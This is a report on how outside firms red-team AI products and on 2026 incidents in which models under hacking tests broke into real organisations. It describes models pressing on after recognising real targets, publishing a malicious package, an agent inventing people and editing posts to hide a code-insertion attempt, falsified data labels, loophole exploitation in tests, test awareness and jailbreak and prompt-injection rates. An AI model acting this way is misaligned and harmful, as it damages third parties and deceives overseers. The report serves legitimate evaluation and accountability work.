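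Sometimes a client does better to run tests itself and have outsiders review them. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the computing power to find out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company ran the experiments itself and had outsiders review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, expects outside assessments to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. A review like OpenAI's does little to add an independent method, because the reviewers see only the experiments that the developer chose to run.

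### Targets, access and credentials

When security firms scope a conventional test, they already define the targets, list the excluded systems and specify the credentials, as a column in the trade publication SC Media points out. For an AI product, the list of targets must also name the model version, the documents the model can search and every tool it can use. A bank, for example, might exclude its payment system or give the firm a copy with invented accounts.

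A firm that uses AI agents to carry out attacks needs to tell them the scope as clearly as it tells its staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes an experiment by AISI. Astra had to solve difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When its instructions did not mention the internet, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but a firm that runs thousands of attempts also has to block internet access.

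The level of access largely determines what a test can find:

| Access | What the firm receives | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | An ordinary account | What an ordinary attacker could do, but seldom why an attack failed |
| Grey-box | The product, plus signals showing which safeguard blocked a request | Where the defences are weakest |
| Safeguards removed | A model without its filters, or a "helpful-only" model trained to answer any request | What an attacker could do after defeating every safeguard |
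| Visible reasoning | The chain of thought, which a model writes before it answers | Whether the model suspected a test or underperformed on purpose |
| Model internals | The weights and the model's internal calculations | Some causes of its behaviour, and how retraining changes it |

The bank can usually offer only the first two, because the developer controls the rest. A firm with too little access may miss a dangerous capability, or exaggerate one because it cannot see the surrounding defences. But deeper access also makes a leak worse, since someone who stole a firm's login to a helpful-only model could ask for anything without being refused.

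Developers do not give every tester the same access. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire. The list did not include the weights. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when it measured how often Astra showed signs of noticing that it was being tested.

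The bank should give the firm credentials created for the test, which expire when it ends. It needs to set up accounts for at least two fictional customers so that the firm can try to reach one customer's records from the other's account. These test accounts also help the bank's security staff distinguish the test from a real attack that starts in the same week.

### Stopping, and meeting real data

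The contract should list the events that stop the test and name someone at each company who can order a stop at any hour. These events should include a request that reaches a system outside the scope, a service that slows down for other users, and the appearance of a real person's data. An agent can send hundreds of requests before a manager can reach the right person, so the firm also needs an automatic cut-off. Even experienced buyers have not settled these terms. After incidents at two outside testers, OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting.

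If the chatbot reveals a real customer's messages, the tester should stop and limit what he keeps, as an independent researcher would, and tell the bank the same day. European and British data protection law normally gives the bank 72 hours to notify the regulator once it becomes aware of a breach that puts people at risk. If the firm waits until its final report to disclose the leak, the bank will find it harder to protect the customer and may face a dispute over when it should have known. The same law requires written terms on how the firm handles any personal data on the bank's behalf.

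### Records, the report and the retest

The SC Media column recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the targets, and the model and safeguards in use. The record should also show whether other customers shared the environment and where the firm keeps the evidence. If a defect is discovered months later, the bank can use the record to find out whether it affected the test.

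The evidence needs to be deleted sooner than the run records. A developer needs the full exchange to reproduce a jailbreak, and OpenAI asks its testers to submit it. But a transcript of a successful attack would also help a criminal, and may contain customers' data. The firm could delete personal data as soon as the bank has confirmed the leak, delete the transcripts after the retest, and keep the run records for several years.

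OpenAI's playbook recommends that a report state the claim under test, the exact system and tools, the number of attempts, the cost, and the tester's checks for misleading results. Such checks can change the result, as they did when METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. Institutes have not agreed on a standard report format, and participants in a discussion summarised by UK AISI doubted that one template would suit every kind of test.

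After the bank fixes a flaw, the firm should repeat the original attack many times and then try variations on it. The parties should agree on the price and timing of this retest at the start. Otherwise the bank has a reason to skip it once its board has the report. The developer may also replace the underlying model without changing anything the bank can see, so the contract should specify whether a new version triggers another test.

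### What each contract term protects

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other.

| Term | Whom it mainly protects | What its absence can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The firm and its staff | The test may be a crime, even though the client paid for it |
| Confidentiality | The client and its users | Details of a flaw may leak before anyone has fixed it |
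| Right to publish | The firm and the public | The client can bury an unwelcome result |
| Indemnity | Whichever party receives the promise | A third party's claim falls on whomever that party chooses to sue |
| Liability cap | Usually the firm | One accident may bankrupt it, or good firms may refuse the work |
| Insurance | Anyone with a valid claim | A small firm's promise to pay is worth only what the firm owns |
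| Notice of faulty test environments | The client | It may never learn that its test was unsafe or its results unreliable |

A bank that hires a red-teaming firm can authorise attacks only on systems it controls, so the firm may also need permission from the model's developer and a cloud provider. If the bank promises permission it doesn't have, the firm's employees may face a police investigation, and the two companies may end up in a contract dispute. An indemnity can cover the employees' legal fees, but it can't keep them out of prison if they are convicted and sentenced to it.

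Parties often split indemnities by fault, so that the bank covers claims that arise when the firm stayed within the scope, and the firm covers the damage when it didn't. An AI agent that ignores its instructions doesn't clearly fall under either case, so the contract should assign that risk expressly. The bank should also read the firm's insurance policy, since a policy written for conventional security testing may not cover an agent that attacks a third party's server. If the contract caps the firm's liability at its fee, the bank bears most of the loss from a serious accident, even if the indemnity assigns that loss to the firm.

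The last term in the table is a recent demand. In 2026 the security firm Irregular discovered that an environment it used to test several developers' models had been open to the internet by mistake. The SC Media column argues that ordinary incident clauses are too narrow for such a defect because they cover only harm to the client's own data or accounts. It proposes that a firm notify every client whose tests passed through a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during someone else's test, and check past runs on request. This seems reasonable, and it takes little work if the firm has kept good records. A small client probably needs the clause more than a large developer, which can put pressure on its supplier without one.

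### Who may publish

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers, which few companies do. One extract lets the tester use its work for non-commercial research and publication if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything the tester learned from a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date. Another extract ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the public version of a product. Neither extract has an exception for a tester who wants to warn another company about a flaw it shares with OpenAI.

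OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but a communications team normally protects the company's image. The review did not remove every awkward statement, since the post warns that its main measurement depended heavily on METR's analytical choices. However, readers cannot tell what an earlier draft contained. A better contract clause would give the client a fixed time to remove specific secrets and let the firm state publicly that something was removed.

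### Who tested the models of 2026

Developers seldom publish how long outside testers had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only samples, so individual figures may be wrong. Tests of undisclosed length may also have lasted longer. The first two rows of this table come from that list, and the rest come from OpenAI's card for Astra.

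| Model | Outside tester | Time | Access | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two pre-release versions | No formal assessment; Apollo needed more time |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days | Two pre-release versions | Summary in OpenAI's card |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Little misbehaviour, which Apollo considered weak evidence |
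| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Not stated | Versions with and without safeguards | 82.9% of harmful biology requests refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Not stated | Isolated environments without internet | 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved; no success against fully hardened targets |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, which sells automated red-teaming | Not stated | Version with safeguards on | Prompt injection succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts |
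| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed red-teaming firms | Not stated | Grey-box | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Governments and non-profits do much of this work too. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. Anthropic also had AISI test Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks. It reports that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were consistent with its own conclusion about how far the models can automate AI research.

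These periods are short. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Among the recent cases miclchen found, METR's three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 came closest to that figure. Apollo acted responsibly when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 on a short deadline, but only a tester that can risk disappointing a client is likely to do the same.

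### How independent the testers are

The developer normally chooses and pays the tester and decides what the tester may see. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports Rumman Chowdhury's complaint that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside firm only partly answers this complaint, because a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to embarrass the client, even if neither side mentions it.

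OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time. METR refuses payment for this work, though it accepts access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it still needs their cooperation to test their unreleased models. It therefore marks each of its assessments as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The assessments without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because their developers publish the weights.

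OpenAI describes its relationships with the four firms that attacked Astra as longstanding. A company has good reason to rehire testers who know its policies and safeguards, because they waste less time. But repeat work can also make a firm dependent on one client, and outsiders cannot check how much of the four firms' income comes from OpenAI because OpenAI does not name them.

A red-teaming firm's ownership can also affect its independence. Cisco bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Check Point, another security vendor, agreed to buy Lakera in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software other companies use to red-team their own AI products. A vendor that sells filters benefits when its testing arm finds problems that filters solve, and an AI developer's rivals may hesitate to reveal their flaws to a company that the developer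 owns. These deals don't show that any test was biased, but a client should ask who owns the firm and what else the owner sells, and ask for notice if that changes during the contract.

Each proposed remedy solves only part of the problem. One is to embed evaluators in the company, where they can question staff and examine internal systems. METR did something similar in March 2026, when it red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Embedded evaluators see far more than outsiders who have only API access, but they depend on the company's goodwill every day.

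Another remedy is to publish methods, so that outsiders can judge the work without trusting the firm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July. The guidance covers tests that software scores without direct human judgement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Such tests are only part of a red team's work. OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, published a guide to red-teaming generative AI in January 2025. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a testing standard but plans to keep it general and leave the choice of methods open.

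A firm can claim to follow published guidance without passing any examination, but accreditation would require someone to examine its testers. Until a recognised scheme exists, the bank can ask for a redacted report from an earlier job, the names of the people who will do the work, and an example of a result that an earlier client disliked.

Testers could also be paid by someone other than the company they test. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No testing firm would then depend on a single developer for payment. But the Forum's members are the companies being tested, so the fund would need managers they could not dismiss. Public funding avoids that problem. AISI already tests models at no charge to developers, but only with the access they agree to give it.

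### Where the law requires outside testing

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but lets a company use its own staff. Signatories to the Code of Practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to giving evaluators access after release. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories may also skip the outside test if an early search finds nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

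California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. Legislators have also addressed outside audits in Illinois's SB 315 and two other California bills. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

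Legally requiring audits brings testing firms more customers but doesn't make the firms better. If many developers need an audit by the same date and few firms are competent, those firms may test less thoroughly or send junior staff. The Code allows for this shortage by making an exception for companies that find nobody qualified.

### What a clean report shows

None of the four private firms found a jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much worse at the task, so a trick that produced a single forbidden paragraph might not have qualified. OpenAI's own searches, which included privileged access to the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, found additional jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company took measures against them. The firms' skilled attackers, who had grey-box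 access, failed to find a broadly useful jailbreak, but one may still have existed.

A small test can miss rare failures. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A firm that had tried only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing none. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So if the bank's firm sees no leak in 1,000 attempts, the chatbot could still leak in up to three of every 1,000 similar conversations, or up to 150 leaks a day for a bank with 50,000 such conversations daily. This estimate also depends on the attempts resembling what real attackers will try, which statistics can't guarantee.

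Models may behave better when they notice a test. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra showed signs of noticing in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in such a short test were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Test awareness matters less for the bank's question, because a leaked record counts as a leak whether or not the model suspected a test.

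The bank can reasonably use a clean report to decide whether to launch the chatbot, provided the firm tested the version that will launch, connected to the same tools and data. The bank could truthfully tell customers that a named firm spent a stated number of days trying to extract other customers' data and did not succeed, but it should not tell them that experts found the chatbot secure.

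## When a test harms someone outside it

A red-teaming contract protects the companies that sign it, but the test may harm an organisation that is not a party to it. This happened several times in 2026 during tests by Irregular, an Israeli security firm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular to measure how well their models could hack. Some of the models broke into the computers of real organisations, and neither Irregular nor the developers noticed until late July.

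### What happened in Irregular's tests

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests, so it must not be able to reach real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

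Irregular had also invented a company as the target of one exercise, and the company's name matched the domain of a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks that an invented name does not belong to an existing company or site, but it missed this little-known domain.

Anthropic describes three cases, each from a different exercise:

- **The shared name.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In every run its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but it carried on.
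- **The software package.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, its reasoning had noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.
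- **The wide search.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding evidence that the company was real.

The other developers have published less. An OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta's model hacked a third-party service. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* adds that Google's models stopped the attack when they recognised a real website, and that Google maintains they did no damage.

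### Who knew, and when

Meta confirmed its case in the first week of August, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta had learned of the problem from Irregular. The table combines these accounts with dates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Constantin.

| Developer | Event | Discovery | Notice to the developer | Notice to victims | Publication |
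|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | None needed; it told Irregular on 27 July | 27 July, but it had not reached one of the three by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | No date published | Irregular, by 29 July | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | No date published | Irregular, in late July | Late July | No date published | First week of August |
| Google | May | Irregular, in late July | Late July | No date published | 18 September |

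Irregular warned OpenAI reasonably quickly, two days after hearing from Anthropic, but the victims waited much longer. One organisation that a model attacked in April heard nothing until late July. Until then, it had no reason to replace the stolen credentials or check whose data the model had seen. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The public learned about the problem over seven weeks. Irregular published its account in August and said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly first. But Google did not confirm its case until September, though Constantin reports that Irregular had told the developers involved in late July. A firm can have good reasons to let its clients speak first, but readers of the August account could not have known that a fourth developer was involved.

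### Who found it, and how many incidents there were

The accounts differ on who found the fault, although they can mostly be reconciled. Anthropic reports that it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack on the company Hugging Face, and that it told Irregular four days later. In its August post, Irregular attributes the discovery to "our review", and OpenAI mentions only the warning it got from Irregular. But according to Globes, Irregular also told the broadcaster CNBC that Anthropic had discovered the problem first. Most likely, Anthropic found the fault and Irregular then traced it to its other clients.

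The number of incidents is harder to settle. Irregular attributes everything to one issue in a single exercise and denies that the developers disclosed materially separate incidents. Anthropic counts three incidents in three exercises. Lahav later told Globes that one operating environment served many settings and that a single configuration error had opened it to the internet. This explanation fits Anthropic's account better but contradicts Irregular's claim that only one exercise was involved. Nevo told the same newspaper that not all of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular, but Anthropic links all three to Irregular's environment.

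Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would tell us something about what models can do, while one badly configured environment is a problem of managing a supplier. That seems right about the cause, but one configuration error can still harm several organisations, and each of them needs a warning and perhaps compensation.

Nobody has published a full count of the victims. The four developers' disclosures add up to eight break-ins if no organisation appears twice. Some probably do, since Irregular acknowledges that several clients' models attacked the same domain, and the total could be as low as three. Neither figure includes the owners of the other systems that ran the PyPI package. The Record reported that Irregular's August post used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of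 Surrey, told the site that the post contained a lot of "marketing spin".

### Why spot checks would have missed it

Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A member of staff who read a random 1% of the transcripts, or about 1,410, would have had only a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 39% of the transcripts, or some 55,000. Irregular adds that the incidents usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, so a reader who skimmed only the beginnings would have been even less likely to find them.

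The true rate in the faulty exercises was probably higher, because the 141,006 runs include every one in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Spot checks by hand are a poor way to catch such rare events, though a reviewer who sampled each exercise separately might have had a better chance of finding one, because four of the six affected runs came from a single exercise.

Testers can check whether a test environment is sealed without reading transcripts. Before each run, a tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. During the run, software can record every outgoing connection. In a test that should have no internet access, any such connection is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do. Anthropic lists checks of this kind, along with real-time monitoring, among the measures that it or Irregular could have taken. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute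 for AI Policy and Strategy called them "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of behaviour that looks malicious, and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of it. This explains well why it is hard to judge a model's actions with software, but it less convincingly excuses the failure to notice where the traffic went.

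### Tests with the internet deliberately on

A tester that lets a model use the internet cannot treat every outgoing connection as a fault. AISI had this problem in July, when it tested seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

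Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

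AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had been relying on general security monitoring, not on a system built to watch the test. One run in twelve was affected, so even a modest spot check of 12 random transcripts would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding an affected one.

Unlike at Irregular, the agents had been given open internet access deliberately, and none broke out of its environment. Their instructions named the network to attack and ruled out several systems, but did not explain what the agents could do on the wider internet. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI had considered the risk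 of open access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. But OpenAI learned of its model's involvement only on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before publication. Irregular had taken two days to pass on Anthropic's warning, though AISI, a government body running its own investigation, may have needed longer to establish which models were involved.

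### Hugging Face and a test with no outside firm

OpenAI was running its own test, without an outside testing firm, when its models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. It was measuring the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment connected to the outside only through a piece of third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr, dates the escape to 9 July, when the models discovered a vulnerability in that software. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they carried out roughly 17,000 actions.

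Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. OpenAI said in its statement that it then reported the vulnerability to the software's maker and helped Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police, according to a comparison of the cases by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

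Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating these cases as the same will lead people to fix the wrong thing. A check for open connections would have protected Irregular but done little for OpenAI, which knew about the connection and trusted it to be secure, or for AISI, which wanted one. OpenAI needed to assume that a model built to find unknown vulnerabilities might find one in its own test environment. The Hugging Face case also shows that testing in-house does not avoid the problem.

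### What the firm, the developer and the victim each owed

Irregular built the environment and controlled its connections, so it bears most of the responsibility for leaving one open. Lahav accepted this in November, when he told Bloomberg that human error and time pressure had left the isolation controls misconfigured. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said the firm had completed it the same day. The firm also chose the fictional company's name and could have checked it more easily than anyone else.

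Irregular's clients also contributed to the time pressure. According to Irregular, they typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each job involves thousands of simulations. A developer that sets such a deadline should ask which checks the firm will have to leave out. Lahav's explanation does not excuse his firm, because a tester that can't make a test safe in three days can refuse to run it.

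Developers decide whether to hand over a model without its safeguards. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access but did not verify this, and did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic also had the transcripts for months. Nevo told Globes that Anthropic's instructions, which Irregular could not see, had contributed to the PyPI case. He described the cause as a combination of the two companies' environments. If he is right, Irregular knew how the network was set up, Anthropic knew what the model had been told, and nobody compared the two. A joint check before the first run could have caught the mismatch.

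Anthropic is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible for an internal investigation, because staff who do not fear blame will admit more. It is not a legal admission, and it should not stop clients from asking what Irregular did wrong.

The victims had no obligations to the testers. Irregular points out that the domain in its exercise lacked several common security measures, and argues that the incident therefore reveals little about the models' abilities. The argument is fair, but poor security does not make an intrusion authorised, though in some countries it might reduce the damages a victim can claim. Victims do have duties to their own customers, which they can hardly meet until the tester explains what the model took. A tester should therefore tell each victim which systems the model entered, what it copied, and which credentials it used and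 when, and should keep the evidence until the victim has what it needs.

The models cannot carry any of this responsibility. Anthropic observed that only its newest model stopped when it recognised a real target, but cautions that three cases are not a controlled comparison. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to stop itself. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski also criticise Anthropic's description of a model as "willing" to take harmful actions as potentially misleading. Such language can distract from the people who configured the test.

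### Why hacking charges are difficult

Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they would have to show that a person or company had the necessary intent. Most offences under the CFAA require intentional access without authorization. Irregular's staff meant the models to attack something, but they thought it was a simulation.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sets out how a court might approach this. Someone who orders an agent to hack a stranger is using it as a tool, and his own intent is enough. If someone instead gives a capable agent a vague goal, the court may ask whether he could foresee the intrusion. If nobody could have anticipated what the agent did, a criminal case becomes much harder to prove. Wilful blindness can also help a prosecutor, since the doctrine treats a person as knowing a fact he deliberately avoided confirming. Nothing published suggests that Irregular did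 this. A firm that made the same mistake today would be in a worse position because it would have had a summer of warnings.

Ballard Spahr suggests applying the CFAA clause that covers recklessly causing damage. That clause requires intentional access, though the damage can be reckless. It may therefore not cover a developer that disables safeguards, tells a model to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it some connection to the outside, even if that conduct seems reckless. Merely reading data may also not count as damage.

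The precedents do not remove this difficulty, because both involve defendants who meant to reach other people's machines, while Irregular meant to reach only its own. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who meant his self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military machines and did more harm than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that Porsche had intentionally sent to a car and that had damaged the car's system.

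The civil case *Amazon v. Perplexity* is more recent but does not settle the matter. Amazon objected because the AI agent in Perplexity's browser entered customers' accounts, with their consent, after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird take the ruling as a sign that judges will apply existing law to autonomous agents. But Amazon had expressly warned Perplexity, while Irregular's victims could not have given a warning.

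In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order mainly makes prosecutors more likely to look at a case. It does not create a new offence or lower the standard of proof.

English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. The Computer Misuse Act punishes reckless impairment of a computer, but only if the person also knows that the act is unauthorised. AISI knew that its agents had internet access, but that does not mean it knew one of them would try to insert malicious code into a stranger's project.

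### Negligence, platform terms and indemnity

A negligence claim does not require intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused a harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Irregular would have trouble denying foreseeability, because it already checked invented names against real websites and the precautions it missed were easy to take. Its best argument would be that it believed the environment was sealed, but that belief was based on a configuration nobody had properly checked. OpenAI could argue more plausibly that nobody expected the models to find an unknown vulnerability in the go-between. The victim would answer that the test was measuring the models' ability to find such vulnerabilities.

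Damages are a bigger obstacle, because most victims of a brief intrusion pay for investigators and lose some working time, and courts in England and many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The $5,000 threshold in the CFAA is easier to meet, but the victim must also prove a violation of the Act.

Under a recent California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't escape civil liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and a developer may still argue that it took proper care.

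Lowenstein Sandler think breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim in the AISI case, since GitHub confirmed that the agent had violated its rules. But only GitHub could bring that claim. It does not help the maintainer the agent tried to deceive, who has no contract with AISI, or a company whose website a model broke into.

A victim of Irregular's tests could sue the firm, the developer or both, and would probably choose a developer with billions in revenue over a firm with about 50 employees. An indemnity between the companies would not limit whom the victim could sue, but it would determine whether the developer could recover the money from Irregular. Neither Irregular nor its clients have published the terms that applied. Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and that relations had become stronger, so a public dispute over costs seems unlikely.

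### Lawsuits and inquiries by December 2026

The known lawsuits come from campaigners, not the organisations whose systems the models entered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled its safeguards and then failed to supervise the models carefully.

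On 12 November four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, but did not sue Irregular. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

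Neither suit is a good test of who should pay for a botched evaluation. California's unfair competition law lets a court order a company to change its conduct or return money, but not to pay damages. Even if the plaintiffs win, the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered will receive nothing from the judgment. The plaintiffs in the November case also ask for so much that a judge could reject the case without deciding whether any particular test was negligent.

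Officials have concentrated on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about Hugging Face. In August, The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victim was considering legal action and whether the police had contacted them, and none answered. As of early December 2026, no victim of Irregular's tests appears to have sued publicly or announced a settlement, and no prosecutor appears to have brought charges. Victims may have settled privately, especially those that do not want customers to know about the break-in.

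### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular and AISI both argue that some tests need internet access, because real attackers have it. A test that stops a model from looking up documentation and downloading tools may underestimate the danger, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's argument for access along with security specialists' criticism of how the companies had built their test environments.

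The argument has some force, but it does not justify what Irregular did. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the tests were supposed to have no internet access, so the open connection was an accident, not a risk anyone had accepted for the sake of realism. Irregular has also shown that it can do useful work without internet access. According to Semafor's source, the firm cut its tests off from the internet completely after the incidents, and its later results for GPT-6 Astra came from isolated environments.

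AISI has a more serious argument because it made a deliberate choice and learned something from it. It had never seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without being specifically told to, and a sealed test would not have produced that evidence in the same form. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Testers who want to study deception can hire people to play the targets, which is somewhat less realistic but does not involve outsiders.

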